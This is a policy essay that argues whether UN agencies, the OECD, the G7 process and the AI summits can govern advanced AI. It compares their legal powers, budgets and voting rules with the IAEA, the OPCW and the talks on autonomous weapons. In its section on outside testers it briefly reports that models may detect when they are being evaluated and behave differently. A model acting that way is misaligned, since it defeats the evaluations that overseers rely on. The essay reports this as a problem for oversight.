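# Why existing international organisations are judged unable or untrusted to govern advanced AI, and what a coalition of states would add

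## The argument and the organisations it is about

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort by states to agree on common rules for AI systems and make sure governments and companies follow them. So far it has mostly produced principles, declarations and expert reports. Controlling advanced AI would be harder. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems at or beyond the current frontier of capability, whose failure or misuse could cause harm across borders. Controlling it would require someone to be able to forbid a dangerous project, find out whether it is going ahead anyway, and stop it.

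Many analysts and some governments doubt that any existing international organisation could do this. (An international organisation is a standing body that states set up, with its own staff, budget and mandate, the mandate being what its founding text allows it to do.) Some of the doubters conclude that a smaller group of states should take the job on. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

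1. Controlling advanced AI requires certain functions, such as inspection and enforcement, that work across borders.
2. Existing international organisations cannot perform those functions.
3. Rival states, above all the United States and China, would not let such an organisation try.
4. A coalition, meaning a limited group of states that act together on a shared aim without waiting for all others to agree, could perform them.

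If all four claims hold, states that worry about advanced AI should put their effort into a coalition instead of waiting for a universal body, an organisation or forum open to all states, such as the United Nations (UN). Few authors defend every step of this argument, and several who accept the middle steps reject the last.

### Why national rules might not be enough

Much of AI policy needs no international body. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay otherwise pessimistic about regulation, concedes that existing laws can deal with most uses of AI most of the time. The case for international cooperation rests on the remaining problems of harm that crosses borders and development that can move to another country.

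At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, pointed to recent outages and cyberattacks. He said AI was amplifying such threats, with systems behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Around the same time, Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told the UN Security Council that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack is now under 24 hours, according to a news summary that ran beside EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Neither statement describes a catastrophe, and Microsoft sells security products, but the statements do explain the worry about harm. The same software runs in most countries, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one place can exploit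 it in the others, while a regulator has authority only in its own country.

On development, the concern is that a ban in one country would let another take the lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think a joint American and Chinese halt, if nobody enforced it elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another developer caught up. These are rough estimates from people who want a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every cognitive task) to be lethal. But anyone who wants a binding limit, for whatever reason, has to consider which other developers could exceed it.

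### What a control body would have to do

A body that controlled advanced AI would have at least six jobs.

- Setting rules: it has to say what is forbidden and above what level. Many proposals put the limit on compute, the computing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that goes into training and running AI systems, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge ideas.
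- Deciding: members have to apply the rules to cases and change them as the technology moves. Under a consensus rule a decision passes only if no member objects. A veto is the right of a single member to block a decision.
- Inspecting: this is the core of verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether states keep an agreement. It may be routine, or it may take the form of a challenge inspection, which one state demands of another at short notice on suspicion of a violation.
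- Protecting secrets: inspectors may come close to model weights, the numbers that store what a trained system has learned. Whoever copies the weights has the system.
- Enforcing: when an inspection turns up a violation, somebody has to stop it or make it expensive.
- Representing those affected: people in countries with no frontier AI company also bear the risks, and they may not accept limits that others wrote for them.

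The last job concerns legitimacy, the accepted right of a body to decide. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, trace legitimacy to whether a body helps states coordinate to their mutual benefit and whether it decides by democratic procedures. A small, quick group could do well on results but badly on procedure, while the opposite could be true of a large assembly.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) instead lists four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and promoting collective security. The six jobs above fall mostly under standards and security. An organisation could fail at nearly all six and still do good science or help poorer countries get access to AI, so judging it unable to control advanced AI does not mean judging it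 useless.

### The organisations

The UN is the largest universal body, with 193 members. Each has one vote in the General Assembly. The smaller Security Council can impose binding measures, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. UN agencies specialise by subject. UNESCO, which covers education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the International Telecommunication Union works on technical standards. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

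Other forums have fewer members. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies, does policy research and adopted AI principles in 2019. The G7, seven large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced systems. The AI summits, a series of high-level meetings, began in the United Kingdom in November 2023 and were later held in South Korea, France and India. They produce declarations and have no inspectors.

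The usual points of comparison are three arrangements for controlling weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system of declarations, accounting and inspections for nuclear material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty banning those weapons and has its own inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectorate.

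The IAEA gets most of the attention, partly because in 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed "something like an IAEA" for the most capable AI systems. The agency's history also shows that an organisation that is unable to govern a technology now may gain the powers to do so later. Roberts and colleagues point out that the IAEA gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, eleven years after its founding.

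### Unable or untrusted

The claim that existing organisations cannot govern advanced AI often appears in the same sentence as the claim that rival states would not let them, but the two need different evidence. An organisation is unable if it lacks the necessary powers, resources or speed, which one can check by looking at its founding text, budget, staff and the time it takes to decide. It is untrusted if the states that would have to obey it fear what it might do. Evidence of this includes votes, refusals, official statements and the terms on which states accepted inspectors in the past.

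*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, gives the broadest recent account of why existing international organisations are unable to govern advanced AI. It argues that most of them have no means of enforcing anything against states or AI companies. The UN also lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up, and spending cuts are making that worse. The United States has withdrawn from several organisations, including the World Health Organization. Private companies build the models and the chips and run the data centres, and regulators mostly rely on what developers choose to report. The paper concludes that no international institution has made substantial progress on global AI governance and that none looks well suited to handling a global AI crisis.

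Some of the evidence is indirect. The paper's most striking comparison is between private spending and two public budgets: the €1 billion that the European Union (EU) allocated to enforcing its AI Act, and the £100 million that the British government gave its AI Safety Institute over two years, less than the major private labs spend in a week. Neither recipient is a UN agency, so the figures make it plausible that an international body would be badly outspent but don't show it directly. UNESCO's record is more direct evidence. Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted its AI recommendation had worked with the agency on the policy tools it proposed, and that the others faced no consequences because the recommendation is not binding.

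A state may distrust an international organisation for any one of three separate reasons. A rival state could steer the organisation from inside, the staff could leak what they see or secretly serve another government, or a majority of members could outvote it.

The United States and China disagreed openly about governing AI at the Security Council in September 2026. The American representative opposed global governance of AI and any shifting of responsibility to international organisations, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to the Russian technology site CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the opposing position as an attempt by some major powers to keep their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Chatham House holds that China cannot accept verification that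 gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If that is right, China's public support for cooperation probably does not extend to inspections of this kind.

A vote in late November 2026 illustrates the majority problem. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes and 42 according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). China, India and Brazil voted in favour; the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU objected. The vote is weak evidence that states fear majority rule, since the draft imposed no controls and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. But a government whose country is home to leading AI companies can infer from the tally that it might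 be outvoted if such votes were binding.

A state that leads in AI may say it distrusts an international body when it would refuse control by any body, however honest, because it wants to stay ahead. CNews quotes President Trump telling the UN that the United States is well ahead of China and everyone else and intends to stay there. Chatham House thinks Washington has no incentive to constrain its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses. A refusal on those grounds is little evidence of faults in the UN, and the same grounds would apply equally to a coalition with real power over American companies.

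More money and a wider mandate would help an organisation that is trusted but unable to govern advanced AI. But they would deepen concerns about an organisation that is not trusted, because a body with inspectors and sanctions can do more damage if the wrong people control it.

Roberts and colleagues make a similar distinction using terms from international relations. First-order cooperation problems arise because no government stands above states, so each is unsure what the others intend and whether anyone will enforce a deal. AI makes this worse because a technical breakthrough can bring economic and military advantage at once. Second-order problems come from dysfunctional institutions. More states have taken part in negotiations since decolonisation, organisations adapt slowly, and their mandates overlap. At least four bodies write AI standards, for instance, which lets companies choose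 the one that suits them. The two kinds of problem make each other worse. Institutions are supposed to reduce rivalry by giving states a framework and a channel for talking, and weak ones do this badly.

### Who accepts which premises

Scher and colleagues come closest to making the full argument. They want a coalition led by the United States and China, and they make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. They prefer few decision-makers so that the agreement can be changed quickly. They admit that the political will does not exist today.

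Chatham House is also pessimistic about existing bodies but reaches a different conclusion. It expects rapid progress only after an AI crisis, and finds that responses to past crises worked best where institutions, expertise and monitoring were already in place. It also gives a reason to doubt coalitions of middle powers, the states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. These states are anxious about access to the technology, which has made them less willing to support strict rules.

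Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen and coordinate existing organisations than build a new central one. They suggest that, legitimacy aside, an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to deal with the key risks, because so few players can develop advanced AI. But small groups of states do not always agree. Roberts and colleagues also report disagreement inside the G7 over what kind of instrument to develop, and little progress in the Global Partnership on AI, which has a narrower membership than the UN.

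Klein and Patrick expect a patchwork of institutions rather than one universal body or one coalition. Some tasks would have broad membership, while those that need shared values, particular capabilities or speed would fall to narrower groups. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* surveys related proposals to extend or adapt existing bodies.

Defenders of the UN put more weight on who takes part. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the UN's advantage is that it brings all countries together on formally equal terms, but concedes that this inclusiveness makes agreement on substance harder. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the UN "a leading force" in the response to AI.

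Guterres accepts much of the case that the UN is unable to govern advanced AI, but he asks all of its members to repair the institution. At a summit in Barbados, he said that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power towards a small number of companies and individuals. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he also asked member states at the summit to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, within a year.

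## Legal powers, staff and money

Founding texts and budgets largely support Guterres's complaint that the UN is not adequately equipped. A body meant to control advanced AI most needs four legal powers: to demand information, enter sites, issue binding rules and penalise whoever breaks them. The table shows which of these powers the main AI bodies have, and its bottom rows cover three weapons-control arrangements for comparison.

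| Body | Demand information | Enter a site | Issue a binding rule | Impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No |
| ITU | Not about AI systems | No | On radio spectrum, not on AI | No |
| UNESCO | Policy reports from governments | No | Its AI text is a recommendation | No |
| OECD | From member governments | No | Yes in law, unused on AI | No |
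| G7 Hiroshima process | No, companies volunteer it | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Periodic reports from parties | No | The treaty binds its parties | No |
| AI summits | No | No | No | No |
| Network of national AI institutes | No, members rely mostly on agreements with companies | No | No | No |
| IAEA | Yes | Yes | Through safeguards agreements | Limited |
| OPCW | Yes | Yes | Through its treaty | Limited |
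| Biological Weapons Convention | Annual returns, with no penalty for skipping them | No | The treaty bans the weapons | No |

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

A four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, created both of the UN's new AI bodies. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote in August 2025.

The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its job is to summarise existing research, so it has no right to see a company's unpublished test results. It produces one report a year, plus shorter briefs. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so if members concluded that a project should stop, they could describe the danger but not recommend stopping it. The resolution also keeps the panel out of military AI, although military use is much of what rival governments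 fear from each other's AI. The panel takes this restriction to cover autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks.

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups. It is a forum for discussion, and its output is a summary by two co-chairs. The UN scheduled the first meeting for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva and the second for May 2027 in New York. The second meeting's co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

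The consultations feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that gave rise to both bodies. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Tony Oweke expects that review between October 2027 and August 2028. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. He writes that the review could lead members to let the Dialogue negotiate outcomes, start work on a legal instrument, or shut the two bodies down as ineffective. On this timetable the UN's AI bodies would not gain stronger powers before late 2027, and even then they might gain only permission to start negotiating.

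The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, at the start of July 2026 after about three months of work. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The panel also found, as Chatham House did, that governments mostly see what developers choose to share. The companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods themselves, and they set their own thresholds for holding back a dangerous model, with no external verification. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is normal.

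Much of this comes from the International AI Safety Report, an earlier expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, who is also one of the panel's two co-chairs. The panel is only allowed to summarise existing research, so the UN report adds more authority than new evidence to the finding. The panel can tell governments that they have too little information, but it has no power to make developers disclose more.

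Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year without needing any government's approval, which makes it faster and somewhat more independent, but governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved. Oweke adds that the founding resolution left the rules of procedure open because states could not agree on them, and that four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies.

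### The older bodies, the treaty and the institutes

Some older organisations have stronger legal powers than they have used on AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) maintains regulations on radio spectrum and satellite orbits that bind governments as a treaty, but its technical standards, including those on AI, are recommendations that become compulsory only where a country writes them into its own law.

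Article 5 of the OECD's founding convention lets the organisation take decisions that bind all its members, and article 3 commits members to supply the information it needs. But the members chose to adopt its AI principles as a recommendation, which is not binding, rather than as a decision. This suggests that giving an organisation wider legal powers may change little if its members don't want to bind themselves.

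Article VIII of UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on what they have done about the organisation's recommendations. This is close to a power to demand information, but the reports cover government policy and would not reveal what a company is training. A state that doesn't report faces no penalty.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds the states that ratify it to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report periodically to a conference of the parties. But Article 3 excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. It also lets each party choose between applying the treaty's obligations to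 private companies and taking other measures. A company training a dangerous system that it had not yet released might therefore fall almost entirely outside the treaty.

The G7 process and the AI summits have no founding treaty. Companies can use an OECD framework to report how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, but they choose whether to report and what to include. Oweke credits the summits with attracting political attention. The first gave governments a shared vocabulary for frontier risks, and the second produced a commitment to link the AI safety institutes of ten countries and the EU. But the third moved towards investment, and he judges the effects of the pledges uneven and unclear.

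The network of institutes is the only item on the list whose members test advanced models themselves, but their powers are national and mostly rest on contracts. Britain's technology department, DSIT, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 models. This is more than the UN has achieved, but a company can decline to renew its agreement.

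The EU is the main exception. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and fine providers that break the rules. So a group of states can give a shared institution legal powers over AI companies. But the EU's 27 members had decades of shared law and courts to build on, and the Act applies to models on the European market, so a developer can avoid it by keeping a model in-house or selling it elsewhere.

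### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* is the most systematic attempt to find the gaps. The institute, an advocacy group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, divides international governance into seven building blocks:

- red lines, meaning prohibited practices
- safety standards
- technical cooperation
- emergency response
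- benefit sharing
- compliance mechanisms
- institutional arrangements

It rates each existing initiative under each block as nonexistent, insufficient or sufficient. Under compliance mechanisms, its standard is strong verification and enforcement, including reliable and secure ways to get timely information on whether states are keeping an agreement. It finds no initiative that covers this or emergency response, which means jointly handling events such as an AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure.

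The institute's stricter test for a compliance mechanism seems right here, because a government hiding a prohibited project would hardly declare it in a report. A looser test might count the reports that states owe to UNESCO or under the Council of Europe convention. The comparison may also be out of date. It still calls the UN's scientific panel "forthcoming", though the panel has now started work and the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*, a newsletter from mid-2026, presents the website hosting the comparison as newly revamped. This probably doesn't affect the finding, since the panel has no role in compliance.

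A survey by the Institute for Law & AI sorts proposals for new institutions into seven models. Today's AI bodies fit the first three, which are building scientific consensus, building political consensus and coordinating policy. Nobody has yet built a body that fits the fourth or fifth, which are enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies.

National governments already have some of the powers that international AI bodies lack. The same newsletter describes how the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new models from the American developer Anthropic, and ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June 2026. No international AI body could have issued or overruled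 that order.

### What the weapons bodies may do

Article XII of the IAEA's Statute lets the agency examine the design of nuclear facilities, require operating records, call for reports, and send inspectors with access to places, data and people. These rights apply only where a state has accepted safeguards. Acceptance became common because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose article III obliges members without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency.

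Even the IAEA, the usual model for AI control, has strong powers to detect violations but weak powers to punish them. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors calls on it to correct the breach and reports the case to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can also suspend its assistance, ask for the return of material it supplied, and suspend the state's membership rights. It depends on the Security Council for anything harsher.

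The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW more legal power. Article III requires members to declare any chemical weapons and related facilities, and articles IV and V require members to destroy them while inspectors watch. Article VI opens parts of the ordinary chemical industry to inspection. Under article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Article XII lets the members restrict a violator's rights, recommend joint measures against it, and take grave cases to the UN.

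The Chemical Weapons Convention's treatment of industry may be the most useful precedent for AI. Chemical companies are not parties to the convention, but Article VII requires each member state to pass laws that apply the prohibitions to people and firms on its territory. An agreement on AI could reach private developers in the same way, so the fact that companies build the models does not by itself prevent an international body from dealing with them.

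The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and offers much less. Article V commits members to consult each other about problems, and article VI lets a state that suspects another of a breach complain to the Security Council. Members spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have created inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but nobody has a standing right to check whether a state is producing them.

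The AI bodies are mostly weaker than the biological weapons treaty. Like the treaty, they have no inspectors, and none has a text that prohibits developing any advanced AI system.

### Budgets and staff

The figures below for the three weapons bodies are round numbers for the mid-2020s, accurate enough to compare orders of magnitude. The figures for the British institute and the private labs come from the Chatham House paper discussed earlier.

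| Organisation | Money | Staff | Inspectors or testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A little over €400 million a year | About 2,500 | Roughly 300 |
| OPCW | About €80 million a year | About 500 | Somewhat over 100 |
| Biological weapons support unit | A few million dollars a year at most, including the treaty's meetings | 4 | None |
| UN scientific panel's secretariat | Existing UN resources plus donations | 12, plus 9 rapporteurs from UN bodies | None |
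| UK AI Security Institute | £100 million over two years | Over 100 technical staff | Drawn from the technical staff |
| Major private AI labs | More than £100 million a week | Thousands | Not applicable |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no guaranteed budget. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources and invites donations. In its first report, the panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic fund, and says it could not have done its work without them. Two of the twelve people in its secretariat handle fundraising and logistics. Such a panel can write a good report, but it would struggle if two or three donors stopped giving.

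According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, UN agencies also fight over digital mandates because donor money is shrinking, and they lobby governments for wording that favours them. Member states wanted the panel's secretariat to draw on a working group of many agencies rather than be handed to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with rapporteurs from the other agencies. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* records that when the UN created the office, UN budget advisers had already asked for a fuller map of existing coordination bodies to avoid duplication.

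The UN's wider finances make growth unlikely. Its first budget proposal for 2026 included additional resources for that office, but a revised proposal cut overall spending by 15.1 per cent and posts by 18.8 per cent compared with 2025. Members approved $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. That fall of about 7 per cent is smaller than the revised proposal's, but it comes with large staff cuts.

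The UN is short of cash, so an approved budget doesn't guarantee that there will be money to spend. Its money comes from members' dues, which many pay late or not in full, and the United States owes the most. In a January 2026 letter, Guterres warned members that unpaid dues could lead to the organisation's financial collapse. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* argues that the panel and the Dialogue need predictable funding to be credible, which is hard to promise while dues go unpaid.

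If the major labs spend £100 million a week, they spend as much as the UN's regular budget in about six months. I think this comparison is less informative than it seems.

An inspectorate does not have to match the spending of the industry it inspects. The IAEA spends well under half of its budget on safeguards, which cover civilian nuclear plants around the world. But the UN has set aside no money for inspecting AI, and has little prospect of finding any in a shrinking budget.

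### What outside testers lack

An international body with the money and a mandate to test advanced models would still need access to the models, people able to design the tests, and computing power to run them.

Access is the hardest to get, because the most important tests happen before release, when only the developer has the model. Testing from outside is also becoming less reliable. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and may detect when they are being tested and behave differently. One response is to train a detector on a model's internal activity, for instance to judge whether the model is being honest, but companies rarely give outsiders the internal access this requires.

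Governments don't have secure access either. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a 30-day review before the release of certain frontier systems, but the review is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute newsletter. The export controls on Anthropic's models applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so as written they would have shut out foreign government testers. An international body testing American models would also risk losing access.

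Testing takes far less compute than training, but it is becoming more expensive. A written quiz is cheap to run, but testing an AI agent (a system that plans and acts on its own using software tools) requires realistic environments in which it can work on long tasks. The panel says few organisations have invested enough to build them. According to the panel, the United States hosted 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China hosted 15 per cent and all other countries hosted 10 per cent. An international tester could rent the computing power it needed, but it might well be renting from a company it was meant to test, or in a country whose developers it was meant to check.

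The UN sets professional salaries by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, while AI companies offer experienced researchers several times as much. The panel says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, but it cites Roberts and colleagues for this, so the two works are not independent evidence. The British institute has hired a hundred-odd specialists, which shows that a public body can recruit in this market if it has money, interesting work and access to the models. The UN's panel currently offers its secretariat no access to the models and very little money.

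### Does capacity follow a mandate?

Defenders of existing institutions can answer that organisations are weak because states have not yet asked them to do anything difficult, and that staff and money follow once states agree on a task. The IAEA is their best example.

The agency started in 1957 with broad formal inspection rights but almost nothing to inspect, because safeguards covered only material that it supplied or that states volunteered. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, dealt with small reactors. By 1968 the Board had extended them to large reactors and to plants that process nuclear fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and in 1971 the Board approved a model agreement under which a state without nuclear weapons places all its nuclear material under safeguards.

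Inspectors under that system concentrated on the material states declared, which was a serious weakness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency had been visiting. The Board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, though states can choose whether to sign it.

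The reply is partly right. The agency did grow to meet its responsibilities, and each large step came after states widened its mandate. The OPCW is an even better example of capacity following a mandate. Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, a preparatory commission recruited and trained inspectors, and they began work within weeks of the treaty taking effect in 1997. The biological weapons treaty, by contrast, has no inspection mandate and, after half a century, still has no inspectors.

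But a mandate does not guarantee money. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the IAEA's members held its regular budget roughly flat in real terms while its safeguards work kept growing. Time is also a problem. The agency took forty years to get from its Statute to the Additional Protocol. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The OPCW took five years to get from an agreed text to its first inspections, which would be a better target, but negotiating that text had taken more than a decade.

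The larger difficulty is that the IAEA's new powers did not apply equally to all states. Comprehensive safeguards bind states without nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore support a stronger agency without exposing their own weapons programmes to it. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose AI models. An AI agency that grew in the same way, with the leading powers exempt, would have inspectors in most countries but not in the two where companies develop almost all of these models.

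## Voting rules and the time they take

An AI body can gain stronger powers only if states agree to grant them, and how hard it is to reach agreement depends partly on the voting rules. Members usually put a proposal on the agenda, give somebody a mandate to negotiate, settle the wording, and adopt the result. If the result is a treaty, each state then decides for itself whether to ratify it.

### Consensus, majority and veto

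Under consensus, any member can stop a proposal at any of the first four steps. Consensus is still a weaker requirement than unanimity, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two UN disarmament officials, explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A government that dislikes a text can let it through and put its reservations on record, as the United States did in July 2025 when it dissociated itself from four paragraphs of a UN report on cyber security. But sponsors who want to avoid an objection usually have to weaken the text, for instance by dropping deadlines or replacing a promise to negotiate with a promise to discuss. Sometimes even that fails, as when the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without a consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

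Majority rules make blocking harder. At meetings held under the treaty on cluster munitions, decisions on substance need two-thirds of those voting and decisions on procedure need a simple majority, according to the rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The president decides whether a matter is one of substance or procedure, but a majority can overrule the president. Opponents therefore need more than a third of the votes to stop a proposal on substance. Its sponsors have to soften the text only until two-thirds support it, even if the rest still object.

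The drawback of majority voting is that the outvoted states may be the ones that matter most. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, including six of the nine nuclear-armed states. The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control on their own terms, so they were probably objecting to this text more than to the idea. Even so, the resolution did not commit them to anything.

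A UN Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes and, except on procedural matters, no veto from a permanent member. Abstaining does not count as a veto, so sponsors often weaken a draft until a reluctant permanent member will abstain. The United States and China both have vetoes, so either could block binding measures on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about vetoes in 1946, over a proposed atomic authority.

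Consensus gives objectors less power in a body that can fall back on a vote. In September 2024 Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement, just before its adoption. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the General Assembly take no action on the amendment, and won by 143 votes to 7. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. Russia distanced itself from parts of the Pact but could not block its adoption.

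### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Russia had more success in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that never votes. The 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members have spent 13 years discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The subject is much narrower than advanced AI, but few other talks have come as close to setting binding international limits on an AI technology.

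The talks grew out of a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator. France, which then chaired the convention's meetings, proposed an informal meeting of experts. Part of the forum's appeal from the start was that a single objection could block a decision, unlike in the General Assembly. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* says this difference clearly mattered to member states.

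UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* shows how slowly the talks on autonomous weapons moved. States met informally from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal expert group that could only explore and agree on possible recommendations. By 2019 they had adopted 11 guiding principles. In 2021 the group met for 20 days and adopted no substantive report. In 2023 it agreed that states must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, which those laws already imply.

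Later that year members asked the group to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will said in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* that the caveats were meant to give "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations".

India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a treaty on killer robots, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025). In 2022 Russia also used procedure to hold up one session for two days, until the chair made the meeting informal. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that this ended the live stream. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless members restricted observers, so the annual meeting also became informal, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting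 made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024).

Supporters of a treaty turned to the General Assembly, where they could win votes. A resolution passed there by 166 to 3 in December 2024 and led to two days of consultations in New York. The consultations gave states another place to talk, but the negotiations stayed in Geneva.

By the time the expert group finished its work in September 2026, 70 parties to the convention, a majority, supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group's final report affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and the final version lost its references to ethics, predictability, and the design and development of the weapons. IANS's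 *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, adds that the two countries also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by an AI system.

The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to turn the report into a negotiating mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) records how the wording changed over the week.

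| When | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
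| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), also describes two more years of work with no commitment to binding rules.

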